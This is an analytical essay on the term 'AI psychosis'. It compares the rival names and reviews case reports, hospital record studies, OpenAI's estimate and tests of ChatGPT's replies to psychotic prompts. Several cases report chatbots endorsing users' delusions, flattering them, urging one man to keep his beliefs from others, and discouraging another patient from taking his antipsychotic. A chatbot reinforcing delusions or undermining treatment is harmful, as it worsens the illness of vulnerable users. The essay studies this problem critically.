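Nielsen and Osler also argue that psychosis involves rigid convictions and estrangement from the world people share, and that someone can love a chatbot or pick up an odd belief from it without either. Companies design chatbots to win affection and trust, so attachment is a predictable response. Nielsen and Osler conclude that calling such people psychotic treats ordinary behaviour as illness, and compare them to filmgoers who mourn a fictional character. They fear that the label will lead users to hide their experiences from relatives and doctors, who might otherwise notice real trouble early.

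Au Yeung and colleagues share the concern about stigma. They see "AI psychosis" as part of a wider habit of describing problems with AI in the language of severe mental illness, as when engineers say a chatbot is "hallucinating". People also use "AI psychosis" as slang for software errors or ordinary heavy use. Lehrer, who attended an event called the "AI Psychosis Summit" in 2026, describes the term as partly a tongue-in-cheek meme.

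The comparison with filmgoers does not fit every romantic attachment. A filmgoer knows the character is invented, but some users in the reported cases believe the chatbot loves them back. Their affection may be healthy even though that belief is false. A clinician can distinguish the affection from the false belief and still use "psychosis" where it applies, so the objection is strongest against careless use of the label.

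Sakata, who has treated such patients, defends "AI psychosis" as shorthand. Landymore argues that a "slight misnomer" should not get in the way of warning people and holding companies to account. Nielsen and Osler accept that a provocative term can help with this, but doubt that the pressure it puts on companies lasts. They note that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after public criticism, then restored some of its friendliness within weeks when users complained that it had become cold.

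Public pressure does not always require the word "psychosis" either. In December 2025, US state attorneys general told AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" AI was a danger to the public and demanded stronger safeguards, though press coverage of "AI psychosis" may have helped prompt the letter. Neither Nielsen and Osler nor Au Yeung and colleagues present data on whether the label discourages people from seeking help, so the harm from stigma is plausible but its size is unknown.

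### Comparing the rival names

Each of the proposed names makes a different set of claims.

| Name | Symptom | Cause | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | Any form of psychosis | Not stated, but readers may infer that AI is the cause | None, though it sounds like one |
| AI-induced psychosis | Any form of psychosis | AI brought it on | None, though it resembles "substance-induced psychosis" |
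| AI-associated psychosis | Any form of psychosis | A link only | None |
| AI-associated delusions | Delusions | A link only | None |
| AI delusions | Delusions | Not stated | None |
| AI delusional disorder | Delusions without other prominent psychotic symptoms | Not stated | A specific disorder |

"AI-induced psychosis" is the term that most strongly implies that AI is the cause. Tong and colleagues prefer it to "AI psychosis" because it is more precise about the origin of the symptoms, but they say they do not mean "induced" causally. Readers will naturally take "induced" to mean "caused", so the term misleads them about what Tong and colleagues believe.

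Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, chose "AI delusions" because it is broader than "AI psychosis" and refers to a symptom rather than a diagnosis. Strictly, psychosis is a syndrome, not a diagnosis, but the choice suits their evidence. They classified 15.5 per cent of their 19 users' messages as showing delusional thinking, but nobody can establish from a chat log alone that its writer has a psychotic illness. However, "AI delusions" could also mean delusions about AI or false statements by AI, which is how the attorneys general used "delusional".

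"AI-associated delusions" avoids most of this confusion. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract with MacCabe among its twelve authors, uses the term. Augustin and colleagues use it more narrowly, for persistent false beliefs that a person develops and elaborates through sustained interaction with AI. Their definition implies that the chatbot contributed to the delusion, although "associated" means only that the two are linked. The definition would exclude the student if she had formed her belief about the angel before she used the chatbot.

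Au Yeung and colleagues call the clinical phenomenon "AI-associated psychosis" and keep "AI psychosis" for the popular label. Their clinical term is better for a patient who has mania or hallucinations as well as delusions, because "AI-associated delusions" would leave out part of the illness. But "AI-associated delusions" is more accurate for the more typical reported case, in which a person has delusions and no other known symptoms.

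## Whether the term overstates what chatbots cause

The term "AI psychosis" can lead readers to assume that the chatbot played a causal role, while "AI-associated delusions" leaves that role open. Whether that assumption goes too far depends on which of four causal claims readers have in mind.

### Four causal claims

A 22-year-old student who talks to a chatbot every night might come to believe that it passes her messages from a dead poet. The weakest claim about the chatbot's role is that it only supplied the content of her delusion. On this view, she was becoming ill anyway, and forty years ago she would have believed the messages came through the radio. A stronger claim is that she was already ill and the chatbot made her worse, perhaps by agreeing with her and keeping her awake. Another possibility is that it brought forward an illness that would otherwise have appeared when she was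 25. The strongest claim is that she would never have become psychotic without the chatbot.

A clinician can establish the claim about content by asking the student what she believes. This claim is also the least surprising of the four, since delusions often reflect the themes of their time, as Caldwell and Ho (2025) point out in *Machine madness*. To show that the chatbot made her worse, the clinician would need to see her symptoms rise and fall with her use of it, and ideally compare her with similar patients who use chatbots less.

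No single case can show whether a chatbot hastened an illness or created it, because nobody knows when the patient would have fallen ill without it. Data on large populations could. If chatbots only hasten psychosis, a rise in new cases among users should be followed by a dip, because some people who would have fallen ill later already have. If chatbots create additional illness, a larger share of users than of comparable non-users will have become psychotic by, say, age 50. Nobody has such data, because ChatGPT is only four years old. Torous's "catalyst" role covers both possibilities.

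A chatbot could be one of several causes of a patient's psychosis, like the drug in substance-induced psychosis. In the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, the head of the university's psychiatry department explains that psychosis often starts when an event such as a breakup or job loss affects a person with an underlying vulnerability. Sceptics therefore cannot refute the strongest claim just by showing that a patient was vulnerable.

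### Three cases with chat logs

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She first used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) after a long spell on call without sleep. During another sleepless night, she pressed it to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and, as her conviction grew, that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with treatment, and she went home after seven days.

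In the log, the chatbot encourages the belief. But Ms. A was also taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and an antidepressant. Stimulants can produce psychosis, and both antidepressants and lost sleep can set off mania in people prone to it. To test whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors check whether the symptoms stop when the patient stops taking it and return when she resumes. Ms. A relapsed three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT, but the relapse does not isolate the chatbot's effect because the other suspected causes had returned too. Her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and air travel had disrupted her sleep again. She was also now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so a chatbot's tendency to agree does not fully explain the second episode.

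*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a case in which the chatbot was probably not the main cause. A man in his thirties took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He spent much of that week talking to ChatGPT about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. It advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that he "might be a prototype for what's next". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot "speculative".

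The chatbot may still have done harm. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he gave its advice as a reason for refusing the drug. He might have refused anyway, as many manic patients do, but on this point the transcript matches his account. His care plan later barred him from using ChatGPT, and he improved over two weeks on the ward. He also slept, took olanzapine and stayed off other drugs during that time, so it is unclear how much the ban helped.

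A Danish case published as a preprint in August 2026 comes closest to supporting the strongest claim. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT endorsed these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. About three months after the upload, his family took him to hospital, where doctors found him manic and deluded. Seven months after his discharge, he was well and working full-time.

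This case lacks some of the confounding factors in the other two. The man's smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, although his family had noticed him sleeping less on a trip, when he began to change. The trip was roughly a month after he uploaded the diary, so his intense chatbot use appears to have started before his first visible symptoms. He believes he would never have become ill without ChatGPT. In the preprint, Østergaard and his co-authors agree, although they acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

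They are more confident than the case justifies. No one has a history of mania before their first episode, and many people who become manic have no affected relatives. The patient was also under strain, with a thesis to finish, serious illness in his family and an injury that kept him from exercising. His recovery isn't evidence that the chatbot was responsible, since he kept talking to ChatGPT on the ward while his symptoms began to ease. Long follow-up could help clarify ChatGPT's role. If he has another manic episode in five years without using a chatbot, ChatGPT probably hastened or shaped an illness that was already developing. If he stays well for decades, their interpretation will be more plausible, though some people have only one episode anyway.

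A more modest claim is that chatbots worsen an existing illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He improved little in six weeks on an antipsychotic, and during those weeks he came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot clearly did not start his illness. It may have hindered his recovery, or he may have withdrawn to it because he was not recovering.

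### Hospital records

Case reports cannot show how common such patients are, so two groups have searched hospital records. Østergaard's group used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that the group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients.

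That figure covers every kind of harm, including suicidal thoughts and calorie counting in people with eating disorders. Delusions were the main problem for 11 patients, about 0.02 per cent of the total. The researchers counted a chatbot as potentially harmful even if it was merely the object of a delusion, so some of these 11 cases may support only the claim about content. The notes for 32 patients described seemingly constructive uses, such as learning about symptoms or relieving loneliness.

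Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a larger search in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care since December 2022, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The abstract of their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes searching for words such as "ChatGPT" and keeping only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients and judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked with chatbot use, and that 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence of chatbot use.

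In this last group, AI became part of the delusion without any recorded conversation with a chatbot. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean summary of the study (Lee, 2026), reports that the raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis and a catalyst in only 3. In most of the others, the chatbot was the object of the delusion. The 28 are 0.013 per cent of the hospital's mental health patients, and the 3 catalyst cases are about one patient in 72,000.

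Seventeen of the 28 patients (61 per cent) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 18 per cent of those who had used AI without apparent harm. Despite this higher share, the raters' classification suggests that chatbots did not start most of these illnesses. Even if all three patients for whom the raters classed the chatbot as a catalyst were in a first episode, the raters gave it some other role in the remaining 14.

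Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. In her explanation, people become ill first and then turn to the chatbot, which can make the illness worse. Doctors' note-taking might also contribute, because a doctor meeting a newly psychotic patient asks about everything that has changed in recent months, but may not ask the same of someone with a twenty-year history of schizophrenia.

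Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to the model's sycophancy. The timing fits that explanation, but it could also reflect that many more people were using chatbots by then and more clinicians had heard of the problem.

The figure of 0.013 per cent is a share of all 215,712 patients, so it does not measure the risk of using a chatbot. Most of these patients had no psychotic illness, and nobody knows how many used chatbots. Among the 45 psychotic patients with documented AI use, the raters judged that 28, or 62 per cent, had AI psychosis. That figure is probably far too high as a measure of risk, since doctors have little reason to record routine uses of ChatGPT, such as writing a cover letter. The study also covers a single medical centre, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

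Both searches could find only what clinicians had written down, and neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg", though he thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of their increase over time. Doctors can easily miss a case, as happened with the young Danish man. He told emergency staff that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, and nobody pursued it. His psychiatrist read the log only months after his discharge, once he had contacted a journalist who had written about such cases. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, observes that other patients mention the chatbot but not what they tell it.

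Reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, give a different impression. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from users and people close to them. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 55 per cent of the reports and a suspected new mental illness, not necessarily psychosis, in 45 per cent. But they often disagreed about which illnesses were new, and the accounts they worked from were brief and unverified. Because everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, Morrin and colleagues treat the results as an early warning and draw no conclusion about prevalence or cause.

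### OpenAI's estimate and coincidence

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 people. The estimate comes from an automated analysis of conversations, so it counts signs in text, not diagnoses. As Au Yeung and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI. It also does not show whether a user was ill before using ChatGPT.

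At this scale, if the software wrongly flagged just 7 in every 10,000 healthy users, those errors alone would produce about 560,000 cases. It might flag a novelist drafting a paranoid narrator, for example. It could also miss a deluded user whose messages look ordinary, so the true number may be higher or lower.

Coincidence is a further difficulty. Suppose that 25 people in every 100,000 become psychotic for the first time each year. This is an assumed round number, since real rates vary with age, place and the way researchers count. Among 800 million users, it gives:

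800,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 200,000 new cases a year

That is about 3,800 a week, even if chatbots have no effect. Many of these people will have confided in a chatbot shortly beforehand. The University of Michigan cites survey data in which 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice. Journalists could therefore find hundreds of people who became psychotic after long conversations with a chatbot, each with a disturbing log, even if chatbots caused none of the illnesses.

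OpenAI's figure of 560,000 covers mania as well as psychosis and includes people who have been ill for years, while the 3,800 are only new cases of psychosis. Subtracting the 3,800 from the 560,000 therefore would not show how many people chatbots harmed.

A real effect could also escape notice. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, they would cause 20,000 more cases a year, but a hospital that normally sees 100 first episodes a year would see 110, which is within the usual variation from year to year. Torous's report that the expected wave of patients never reached his clinic is therefore evidence against a large effect but not against a modest one.

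### Tests of the chatbots

In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues directly tested whether chatbots respond badly to psychotic statements. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026), they wrote 79 prompts expressing symptoms such as suspiciousness or grandiosity, and 79 neutral prompts of similar length and wording. They gave all of them to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were.

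For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high after a psychotic prompt as after a neutral one, which does not mean that bad replies were 43 times as common. If 5 per cent of replies to neutral prompts had been less than appropriate, for instance, that ratio would put the figure for psychotic prompts at about 69 per cent, or 14 times as high. GPT-5 Auto did better, but its replies were still much worse after psychotic prompts than after neutral ones.

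The neutral prompts make this good evidence for the mechanism that Østergaard and others propose, because they show that the psychotic content made the difference and that ChatGPT did not simply answer everything badly. Other tests use whole conversations, which are closer to the reported cases. Au Yeung and colleagues describe one in which every model reinforced simulated users' delusions to some degree and offered a safety intervention in only about 40 per cent of the turns that called for one.

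But no patient read any of these replies. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how often deluded people write such things to a chatbot, how much they believe the answers, and whether they end up worse than they would have been without it. Replies also differ between products. Shah and Morrin's patient later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time Shen's results appeared, so her figures describe models that users were moving away from.

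### Østergaard and the sceptics

Østergaard now has more evidence for his "quite certain" belief in a causal relationship than the letters he has received since 2023. His group has published the Danish record study, and he has helped to write up the young man's case. In an interview with Aarhus University, he says that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, but he accepts that a causal link is difficult to prove. These statements are compatible, because a doctor can reasonably advise a patient to avoid a probable danger before anyone has proved it.

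Sarma is more doubtful. He told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though "we don't know for sure". He prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because "AI psychosis" implies that AI directly causes the illness. Joseph Pierre prefers it too, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Both men want to avoid implying a cause, even though they helped write the report on Ms. A and saw in detail how a chatbot can encourage a delusion.

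*The Parallel Consultation* is stricter than Østergaard or Sarma and concludes that the evidence cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse. By a strict standard of proof this is right, because no study has compared similar patients who did and did not use chatbots. But the evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis is much better than the evidence that they cause new illness. In chat logs, chatbots endorsed delusions as patients grew more convinced of them, and chatbots did the same in tests. The Vanderbilt raters also saw the chatbot as an amplifier six times as often as they saw it as a catalyst.

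A trial could test whether chatbots worsen psychosis without exposing anyone to additional risk. Researchers could take patients who already use chatbots heavily, help a randomly chosen half cut down, and compare the two halves' relapse rates. They could not ethically test whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy young people by assigning them to months of flattery from a chatbot. Instead, they would have to follow heavy users and similar non-users for years, with chat logs that begin before anyone's first symptoms.
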